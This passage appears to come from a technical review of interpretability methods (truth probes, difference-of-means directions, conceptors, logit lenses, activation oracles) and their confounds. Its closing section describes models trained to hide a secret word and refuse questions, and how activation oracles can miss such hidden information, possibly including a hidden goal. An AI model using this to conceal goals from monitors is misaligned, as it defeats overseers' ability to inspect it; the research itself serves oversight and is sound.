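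Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails. Suppose a probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when a question has some yes-no property, such as mentioning an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so the probe is perfect by the method's own standard, even though the property may have nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. But if there are fewer training vectors than coordinates, a linear probe can usually come close on the training set.

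Their experiments showed that training does find such probes. In one, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%) for every unsupervised method they tried. PCA and a standard clustering method sorted the prompts by the random word instead, as did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their starting weights. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations did contain the information about the reviews.

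In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review. Alice's opinion was also random, and the methods predicted it instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may instead have tracked whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt. Another experiment is less open to that objection because Alice gave no opinion on the final question. She answered earlier questions correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search runs predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies, while PCA and clustering still mostly gave the right one.

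Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later explained why in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. The second term of the loss rewards large scores, and for a direction of fixed length, large scores come from wherever the vectors vary most. Without that term, though, the method can't distinguish opposite scores from scores that are both close to zero. For example, a pair of vectors might score 3 and −2.8 along one direction and 0.1 and 0.1 along another. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.2, so they look equally consistent, even though only the first pair has opposite signs.

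Schouten and Bloem therefore made the sum small relative to the size of the scores. This turns the search into a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the starting weights. The new version did about as well as the old one where the old one worked. They found that the datasets on which the old version was unreliable did not isolate a single contrasting feature, which better mathematics cannot fix.

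Later methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wide range of them, including some that only prompt the model and don't use its activations. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most scores fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation in one solution, and by less than 2 with a change of tense.

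They also used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated in this dataset. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method without labels on the task, except combinations of many PCA directions, still gave predictions that matched political leaning better than accuracy. A probe trained with labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, failed too. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because these methods would be most useful where nobody knows the right answers and so nobody could see that the direction was tracking something else.

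### Directions for correct code

Programs make a good test case because researchers can run them to check whether they work. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) paired each correct solution to a programming task with a failed attempt, then used linear artificial tomography to find a direction in each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used these directions to pick the correct program out of four, a task where guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

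When the fitting and testing tasks came from the same benchmark, accuracy ranged from about 41% to 61%, better than asking the model or using the probability it gave to each program. Results were erratic with other fitting data. For one model, accuracy was only 12.2% on BigCodeBench, a set of realistic tasks, when the direction was fitted on tasks and solutions written by another model. Ribeiro and colleagues left open whether the direction reflects an understanding of the code or superficial patterns that go with correctness.

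The contrast may be picking up superficial patterns, because the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and language models always wrote the three wrong ones. On BigCodeBench, the reference solution was the most probable of the four only 5–6% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance, so the models clearly responded differently to it than to code written by other models. A direction that tracked where a program came from would do very well on this test.

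In a second experiment, the model had written every candidate itself, so a program's origin gave no clue to whether it was correct. The direction fitted on BigCodeBench did slightly worse than a random choice in all four models. With Mistral, for example, the program it ranked first was correct for 1.4% of tasks, compared with 3.5% for a random choice. The differences are small because the tasks were so hard that few candidates were correct. The direction fitted on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, did clearly better than a random choice in one model and clearly worse in another.

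*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* followed up with 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, fitting data, benchmark and model. Average accuracy depended heavily on the fitting data, especially for BigCodeBench:

| Fitting data | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, a set of beginners' tasks | 35% | 43% |
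| Tasks written by a model | 22% | 42% |

The difference of means did better than PCA on both benchmarks. For the other choices, no single option was best everywhere. For instance, averaging over the program's tokens worked better than using the last token on BigCodeBench but worse on HumanEval.

The researchers then tried to remove the accidental differences. They made the incorrect programs by introducing one small fault into the correct ones, such as changing a + b to a − b, and kept only those that failed the tests. This removed nearly all differences in style, length and origin. A direction fitted on these pairs was 83.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench. When it was used to pick the correct program from the benchmark's usual four, it was right only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a direction fitted on the ordinary pairs. The choice of layer was part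 of the problem, since choosing it on the benchmark itself raised the score to 32.9%. On HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% with the ordinary pairs to 47.6% with the single-fault pairs.

A clean contrast can also pick up the wrong thing. The researchers conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging independent attempts. A direction may score below chance because it tracks how unlikely the code is under the model. A random fault makes a program less likely, so the incorrect program in each controlled pair is the less likely one. Among the benchmark's usual four programs, the reference solution tends to be the least likely, so the direction would rank it last. Researchers could test this explanation by matching the programs in each pair on the probability that the model gives them.

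### What each check can rule out

Suppose that in some dataset every true statement ends with a full stop and no false one does, and that a researcher's "truth" direction in fact tracks full stops. The usual checks would give roughly these results:

| Check | Accuracy | Exposes the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 100% | No |
| Refitting on shuffled labels | 50% | No |
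| Random directions | 50% | No |
| A classifier that sees only the text | 100% | Yes |
| Another domain, where full stops are unrelated to truth | 50% | Yes |
| New sentence frames, all with a full stop | 50% | Yes |
| Pairs in which only the false statement has a full stop | 0% | Yes |

Shuffling the labels shows what the fitting procedure produces when there is nothing to find. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling cut the accuracy of a three-way probe from 69–91%, depending on the model, to 33%. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), researchers trained probes to tell whether a model had answered medical questions correctly. Shuffling lowered the AUROC from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.49, and they concluded that the probe detected correctness and not some spurious structure. The test doesn't support that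 conclusion, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any confound. Their results also show that picking the best of many layers can inflate the score, since the best layer reached 0.62 with shuffled labels in one case.

A more careful control shuffles the labels in a way that preserves the confound. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested whether the unembedding vectors of tokens reveal categories of meaning. It shuffled the category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so any advantage from those properties would remain after shuffling. It also trained a probe on such properties alone. But the shuffle test is fairly coarse, because with 20 shuffles per category the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

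A control task checks whether a probe is so flexible that it could learn almost anything. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the idea in 2019, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies it to small models that track a changing state, such as whether a count is odd or even. The control probe has the same capacity as the real one, but its labels come from other sequences. On the odd-or-even task, its accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probe reached at least 99.97%. The real probe was therefore not just memorising, but a control task cannot show which property of the input the probe relies on.

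Comparing a direction with random ones shows whether two groups are so different that almost any direction would separate them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in six models for a direction meant to distinguish tests from real use. The random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer. Their average would be about 0.5 on any data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, but the individual scores were also close to 0.5. However, the tests came from one dataset and the real conversations from another, so the direction could still be tracking topic or style.

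Compressing each vector into a few random combinations of its coordinates sounds similar but is a different check. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 64 such combinations and warns against treating the result as chance level, because the combinations keep some of the original information. The paper also includes a classifier that is given only the surface text. If that classifier does as well as the probe, wording may explain the probe's success, but this isn't proof, since the words of a text also carry its meaning.

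Changing the sentence frame tests whether a direction depends on the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable prompts for TruthfulQA, and instructions to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate on Chinchilla. They argue that a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. The result means that one prompt isn't enough to test a direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction was wrong, because the instructions might have changed what the model computed. Fitting on several prompts at once did not consistently improve accuracy in their experiments.

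The most direct check uses examples where the concept and the feature that usually accompanies it don't occur together. Most English plurals end in -s, so a direction for grammatical number might track that letter instead. A researcher could test it on "the children", which is plural but doesn't end in -s, and "the bus", which is singular but does. If the direction tracks the letter, it will misclassify both.

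*Retrieval is Enough* reports a test of this kind for ten concepts, including the one about JSON. The hard negatives were texts on the same topic that lacked the concept, such as code that handles data without mentioning JSON. When these were the only negatives, the AUROC of directions built from sentence pairs fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.856. The AUROC of a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors fell more, from 0.877 to 0.756, which suggests that the model had relied partly on topic. Each concept had only two to eight hard negatives, so a few texts could account for much of the difference.

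## Is a concept a single direction?

Even a contrast without confounds gives only one direction, which may not capture the whole concept. The activation vectors for a concept form a cloud of points that may be wide or bent, and a difference of means ignores the cloud's shape.

### What the hypothesis claims

Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022, and found that its meaning varies between papers. In the strong version, a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, and in the weak version, it represents some of them this way. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute,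 because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of the features the network represents as directions.

The hypothesis also bundles together three claims, any of which could hold without the others:

- Projecting an activation vector onto some direction shows whether the concept is present.
- Adding some vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.
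- The vector for two concepts together is the sum of their separate vectors.

None of these implies that a concept has only one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates being linear from being one-dimensional. He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and become more intense when scaled up. A feature for the days of the week could take up two dimensions and still meet both conditions.

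Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linearity should name the model, layer, feature and data, and state how much error it allows. Their example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's were 99% accurate. A stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, and no single projection can compute this exclusive-or. A researcher who had tested only colour would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

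### Park's formal version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the first two claims precise for the model's output step. They define a concept as something that can change in isolation, such as male versus female, and specify it with pairs of words like "king" and "queen". Write γ(y) for the unembedding vector of word y. The concept has a linear representation if there is a direction γ̄ such that, for every pair,

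γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ̄, with α > 0,

where α can differ from pair to pair. The reading claim follows immediately. If λ is the final activation vector, the model's log-odds for "queen" over "king" are λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which equals α times the projection of λ onto γ̄.

Steering a concept requires a different vector from reading it. Suppose the reading direction is (1, 0) for male versus female and (1, 1) for English versus French. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the score for female by 1, but also raises the score for French by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the score for female by 1 and leaves the score for French unchanged, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. So the steering vector has to be perpendicular to the reading direction of every concept that should stay fixed.

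Park and colleagues found that multiplying γ̄ by the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix turns it into the other kind of vector. The covariance matrix describes how the unembedding vectors vary across the vocabulary. If it has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), multiplying by its inverse turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), as required. The inverse also defines their causal inner product, a replacement for the dot product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

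They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. They could also steer the model's output. For example, after "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

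The cosine between a reading direction and a steering vector can also change when the model's outputs don't. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every final activation vector and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding vector. The outputs stay the same, but the steering vector (1, −1) becomes (2, −1) and the reading direction (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0), so the cosine between them rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. Comparing them requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles, which the linear representation hypothesis doesn't supply.

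The theory covers only the vector just before the unembedding, while most of the methods described above read middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in those middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. The evidence from perpendicular directions is also weaker than it looks, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same geometry practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't appear. This is probably because almost any two directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, as the earlier arithmetic on random directions showed.

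### Same averages, different clouds

Here are two small datasets, each with two positive and two negative examples:

| | Narrow clouds | Score on (2, 2) | Wide clouds | Score on (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 2) | 6 | (1, 4) | 10 |
| Positive | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, −2) | −2 |
| Negative | (−1, 0) | −2 | (−1, 2) | 2 |
| Negative | (−1, −2) | −6 | (−1, −4) | −10 |

In both datasets the positive examples average (1, 1) and the negative ones (−1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2) each time. Scoring examples along this direction with a cutoff of 0 classifies all four narrow examples correctly but only two of the wide ones. No other cutoff would get all the wide examples right, because one negative example scores higher than one positive one. A linear probe classifies them all correctly by using only the first coordinate, which is 1 for every positive example and −1 for every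 negative one.

The difference of means fails because the second coordinate varies so much within each group. A standard correction gives less weight to directions in which the groups vary a lot. In the wide dataset, the variance within each group is 0 along the first axis and 9 along the second. We add 1 to each variance to avoid dividing by zero, then divide the difference of means, (2, 2), by the results to get (2/1, 2/10) = (2, 0.2). The four scores are now 2.8, 1.6, −1.6 and −2.8, so a single direction is enough to separate the groups here, although it can't be found from the averages alone.

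Sometimes no single direction separates a concept's positive examples from its negative ones. If the positive examples are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and the negative ones are (0, 2) and (0, −2), both groups average to (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. The groups differ only in shape, with the positive examples spread along the first axis and the negative ones along the second.

### Opposites, or presence and absence

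The choice of comparison also changes the direction. Suppose the first coordinate tracks how favourable a film review is and the second tracks whether the text expresses an opinion. A positive review is at (1, 1), a negative one at (−1, 1) and a plain statement of the film's length at (0, 0). Subtracting negative from positive gives (2, 0), a direction for favourable versus unfavourable. Subtracting neutral from positive gives (1, 1), which mixes favourable with opinionated. Along (1, 1), the negative review scores 0, the same as the neutral statement.

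Some concepts, such as being an animal, have no opposite, so the only contrast available is between presence and absence. Park and colleagues extended the formal theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

### What a conceptor keeps

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, studied both kinds of contrast with a tool that describes the whole cloud. A conceptor is a filter that keeps the directions in which a set of activation vectors varies most and shrinks the rest. If R is the covariance matrix of the vectors, the conceptor is

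C = R(R + λI)⁻¹,

where λ is a number that the researcher chooses and I is the identity matrix. Along an axis with variance r, the filter multiplies the vector by r/(r + λ). For the cloud of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the variance is 4 along the first axis and 0 along the second. With λ = 1, the filter multiplies the first coordinate by 0.8 and the second by 0. It therefore keeps most of (2, 0) and removes (0, 2) entirely, although the two clouds have the same average.

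The researchers proved that a conceptor fitted to two opposing groups together is the sum of three parts. The first is the average of the filters for the separate groups. The second comes from the distance between the groups' averages, corrected for spread as in the toy example above. The third comes from differences in the shapes of the two clouds, and is zero if the shapes are identical.

They tested how much these parts help in five models, for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. They left one topic out when fitting each conceptor, then checked how well the filter preserved the contrast between the two sides on that topic. In all 270 comparisons, the full filter did better than versions without one or both of the last two parts. But even 20 directions didn't always capture a new topic. The 20 directions covered 96% of the squared length of the new topic's difference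 of means for sentiment in Qwen 2.5, but only 30% for depression in OLMo 3.

Using 20 directions instead of one also preserved more of each sentence's activation, adding 7.2 percentage points for sentiment, 13.2 for depression and 15.1 for political stance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain could come from topic or wording, so it doesn't show that political stance has 20 parts.

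For other purposes, one direction did as well or better. At predicting which side a text was on, the single difference-of-means direction beat 20 directions in 25 of 30 conditions. In a steering test, a judge model decided whether each response expressed the target more strongly than an unsteered one. The full conceptor won 47.1% of the time, a conceptor cut down to one direction won 50.1%, and adding the difference of means won only 13.4%. Simply prompting the model won 74.4%. Because the one-direction conceptor did so well, the advantage over addition can't come from having more directions. It may come from which direction the conceptor keeps, or from the conceptor's effect depending on the input, whereas addition makes the same change to the activations for every text.

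The kind of contrast mattered more when the goal was to make positive texts look more positive and negative texts more negative. Conceptors with 20 directions did both in all 30 conditions when fitted to opposites, but in only seven when fitted to presence and absence. Pushing each text along the line between the two opposing averages, in whichever direction it already leaned, also succeeded on average in all 30 conditions, though less consistently across topics. For this purpose, comparing opposites and adapting to the input seem to matter more than the number of directions.

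### Self-harm text across layers

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) compares the difference of means with linear probes at every layer of four small models. It uses two sets of social media posts, one of 400 and one of 600, and half the posts in each set are about self-harm. It measures how well the two groups separate along the difference of means with Cohen's d, the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group.

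If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, d also determines the AUROC that the single direction would achieve. The last column gives this value for the larger set of posts, at the layer where the probe did best:

| Model | AUROC of the probe | Cohen's d | AUROC that d implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.923 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.952 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.972 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
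| Gemma-3-4B | 0.969 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

A single direction loses little in the Llama and Qwen models but a lot in Gemma. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma encodes information about self-harm across many dimensions. The wide clouds above show another possible explanation. There, the first coordinate alone separated the groups, but the difference of means failed because of one noisy coordinate. Correcting Gemma's direction for spread would help tell these explanations apart.

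The values of d may also be too high, because the researchers appear to have scored the same posts they used to find the direction, whereas they tested the probes on held-out posts. On the smaller set, Qwen's d of 0.95 would imply an AUROC of 0.75, higher than the 0.703 its probe achieved.

The best layer for the probe isn't always the best for a single direction. In Llama 3.2-3B, on the larger set, d peaked at 2.20 in layer 14 of 28, while the probe kept improving until layer 27, where d was 2.08. The researchers report this as an example from one model and one dataset, and the drop in d is small, but it fits the idea that later layers add information about self-harm that doesn't lie along the line between the averages.

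The direction also changed with depth in all four models. The cosine similarity between directions from neighbouring layers averaged 0.76 to 0.92, but between directions from the first and last thirds of a model it averaged only 0.14 to 0.38. This agrees with Henry's results for 17 other concepts and means a monitor for self-harm would need a separate direction for each layer it reads.

### Counting characters along a curve

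All the concepts so far have two sides. A quantity with many values can take a shape that no single direction describes. The most detailed example is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, where Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text, as in old emails. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, then determine whether the next word will fit.

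When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe on the residual stream still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the count is a single direction. The probe can succeed for the same reason that you can tell from your height how far you have climbed a spiral staircase, even though the stairs also turn.

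The curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, 150 well-separated positions would need some very long vectors, and the model's normalisation step would squeeze them together again.

The other advantage is that the model can compare two counts. An attention head compares vectors with a dot product, so suppose the line width is 50 and the head has to notice when the count gets close to it. If counts lie on a line, the dot product is just count times width. If they lie on a circle, with count n at an angle of 2n degrees, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

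| Character count | On a line | On a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2,250 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 0.50 |

On the line, the result keeps growing, so nothing marks the boundary. On the circle, it peaks when the count equals the width, and rotating one set of vectors by 10 degrees moves the peak to 45, just before the line of text is full. Attention heads in the model do something very similar, rotating one curve to line it up with the other at a small offset. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

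The researchers also changed the model's apparent count by swapping in the average vector for another count. Making this swap within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

Other curves follow the structure of the concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles for concepts that repeat, such as days of the week, and changed a model's answers predictably by moving its activations around the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that colour names and descriptions of temperature also change smoothly as activations move along a curve. Moving in a straight line can fail because the midpoint between two opposite points on the circle of days is its centre, which doesn't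 represent any day.

These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis if a "direction" has to be one-dimensional, but they don't refute linearity in Olah's sense. Each point on the curve has its own direction from the origin, so a researcher can still detect "about 40 characters" by projecting onto that point's direction, but no single direction describes how all 150 counts relate to each other.

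### The polytope objection

Some researchers doubt that a direction has a fixed meaning, because the blocks that read it are not linear. Suppose two neurons in an MLP block read the same feature, which has strength x, and one outputs ReLU(x) while the other outputs ReLU(x − 2). At strength 1 the feature produces (1, 0), and at strength 3 it produces (3, 1). These vectors point in different directions, so they may mean different things to later layers.

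Each such neuron splits the space of possible inputs along a flat boundary and is on at one side and off at the other. Together, these neurons cut the space into regions called polytopes. The block acts as one fixed linear function within each polytope, and neighbouring polytopes usually have similar functions. On this view, the natural unit of meaning is a group of neighbouring polytopes, and a direction is reliable only within that group.

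The main reply is that normalisation rescales the residual stream to a roughly constant length before each transformer block processes it, so tripling the whole vector's length has almost no effect. This would also make it hard for a model to store meaning in a feature's exact strength. For example, if an unrelated feature changes (1, 0) to (1, 3), rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the first coordinate to 0.32. Any meaning that depended on this coordinate being near 1 would be lost, so training should favour meanings that depend on direction.

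This reply seems right about the length of the whole vector, but it doesn't remove the objection. Changing the mixture of features still changes which neurons are on, and a direction alone can't predict what the block will then do. The two views also overlap more than they seem to, because if all the boundaries pass through the origin, each polytope is a cone, which is a range of directions.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea of local meaning into a practical method, though its regions are clusters of activations, not polytopes. The method describes each activation vector by the region it falls in and its position along ten directions specific to that region. In Llama-3.1-8B, one region covered films, and its directions separated genres. Another contained uses of the word "National" in different contexts. Broad concepts such as emotions spanned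 several neighbouring regions. Moving activations towards the centre of a region usually steered the models better than using features from a sparse autoencoder.

### When one direction is enough

One direction is usually enough to represent a concept when the concept has two sides, the researcher only needs to detect it or push it one way, and the direction comes from similar text and the same layer where it will be used. Even then, the difference of means may be the wrong direction, so it helps to compare it with a probe on held-out examples. If the probe does much better, the researcher should correct the difference of means for the spread of the activations before concluding that the concept needs more dimensions.

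One direction is a poor summary of a concept with many values. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on six such concepts, including animals, countries and years, in *MAxBench*. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, steered the model towards those points, and checked whether it wrote about the concept and covered its full range. The most reliable methods used several directions starting from the concept's average activation. Much of their advantage came from the starting point rather than the directions. The single directions in the test started from zero, so they lacked information about both the location and the shape of the concept's cloud of activations.

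For a concept with ordered values, researchers can check the shape directly by averaging the vectors for each value and counting the dimensions needed to represent the averages. A high R² can't replace this check, as the character counts show. Some relations may have no simple shape. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a linear function mapped countries to their capitals, but none mapped companies to their chief executives, even though earlier work had found that models learn both relations well. Linear functions tended to work for pairs that often appear together in the training data, so directions may be least reliable for rare facts.

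## Can an activation vector be translated into words?

A direction built from contrasting inputs measures only the concept the researcher chose. Comparing honest statements with dishonest ones, for example, won't reveal that the model also represents the user as a native Russian speaker. Other methods start from the vector and produce text, so the researcher doesn't have to pick a concept first. The simplest return a list of words, and the most recent return several paragraphs.

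### The logit lens

A model normally applies its output step only to the final vector. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies that step to vectors from earlier layers. It shows which token the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. This works, at least roughly, because every block adds to the same residual stream, so a vector from the middle of the model uses the same coordinate system as the final one.

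In the toy model used earlier, the unembedding vectors were (1, 0.5) for "does" and (−0.5, 1) for "do", and the final vector (2, 1) gave "does" a probability of about 92%. If the vector halfway through the model is (0.5, 1), "does" scores 1 and "do" scores 0.75, so "does" has a probability of only 56%. A researcher can repeat this at every layer to see how the prediction develops.

The lens works better on some models and layers than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in one test on GPT-Neo-2.7B and was also unreliable on BLOOM. One reason is that a feature can have different directions at different layers, as Henry's measurements also suggest. The tuned lens uses a correction trained for each layer, and it produced sensible predictions where the original lens failed.

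The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is a newer related method. It replaces the remaining layers with their average Jacobian, a table of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026).

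All three lenses answer in single tokens. A vector that represents a suspicion about the user may have no token that expresses it.

### Contrastive projection

In the middle layers, the logit lens often returns the same common words for almost any input. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The lens gave words such as "not", "made" and "more" after both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Tuomi then subtracted the "cold dog" vector from the "hot dog" vector and applied the lens to the difference, which gave food words such as "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onwards. Subtracting the other way round gave "grooming", "Paw" and "Bark".

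In a toy version, the hot-dog vector is (10, 1) and the cold-dog vector is (10, −1), so the difference is (0, 2):

| Word and its unembedding vector | Hot dog | Cold dog | Hot minus cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "more", (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "delicious", (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| "barking", (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |

"More" wins for both inputs, but it disappears from the difference because both vectors contain the same amount of it.

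This is a contrast pair again, except that the words come from the model's vocabulary and not from the researcher. The pair still limits what can appear, so Tuomi gives three rules for matching the inputs, on top of making them equally long:

- Both prompts should open with the same few words. The vector at the first token is about 20 times longer than the others, so any difference there swamps the rest. Writing "the" for "The" at the start of one prompt was enough to push the food words down the list at layer 20.
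- Both prompts should have the same token at the position of the reading. Tuomi compared reading a novel with watching a lecture, with both sentences ending in "dull". The difference gave "novels" and "literary" on one side and "lectures" and "seminar" on the other. When one sentence ended in "boring" instead, word endings such as "ly" and "ers" dominated until the last few layers.
- To show what a position stores for later use, both prompts should predict the same next token. "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" both lead to "is", and at "Japan" the difference gives words about places and words about money. One token later the predictions differ, and the difference gives "Tokyo" and "London" on one side and "yen" and "dollar" on the other.

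Even a well-matched pair such as "hot dog" and "cold dog" can differ in several ways, including temperature, whether the thing is a pet, and whether people eat it. Tuomi therefore averaged the differences between "hot dog" and five other dog phrases, including "angry dog" and "stray dog", to cancel the incidental contrasts. At the word "dog", the highest-ranked food word rose from 17th to 3rd in Pythia-1.4B, but only from 60th to 20th in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yet a linear probe trained on other food and animal nouns classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with near certainty in both models. A word's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks that information.

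The words that appear can also vary between networks. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights all contained the same distinction, but the overlap between their top ten words was only 0.08. "Fried" is therefore good evidence that Phi-2 separates the two prompts, but another model could separate them in the same way and produce quite different words. Tuomi also says that the published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings.

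### Activation oracles

A list of words still needs someone to interpret it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer in ordinary sentences when asked about another model's activation vectors. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made their oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study.

The oracle receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the first two question marks are placeholders for two vectors. After the oracle's second layer, the software rescales each vector v to the length of the oracle's own vector h at that placeholder, and adds it:

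h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the software rescales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). Rescaling gives vectors from any layer a suitable size, but it also discards any information in v's length.

The training set had about a million examples, with three kinds of question. Some asked about instructions that the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. The rest asked for up to 20 tokens just before or after the place where the vectors came from. Questions of this last kind need no labels, so any text can supply them.

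The hardest tests required information that was not in the text, so an oracle that only reconstructed the input would fail. In one, researchers had trained a model to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. In another, researchers had trained models on facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a name. For three open models, the oracles gave the right favourite food or other attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

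These results are impressive given that the oracles had never been trained on vectors from altered models. But they were usually wrong on both tests, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often answer even when they have little evidence.

### Blind spots and false confidence

One might expect an oracle to get better at reading a secretive model by training on that model's vectors. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on vectors from these copies or from the original model. The effect was clearest for copies that trained only on the game and gave hints freely:

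| The oracle trained on vectors from | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

(The rates are much higher than 21% partly because this was an easier setting, in which many of the vectors came from responses that contained hints.)

Linear probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but left it out of its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in every training vector but was almost never part of a correct answer. If so, an oracle might learn to ignore anything that a model represents all the time, possibly including a hidden goal. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller.

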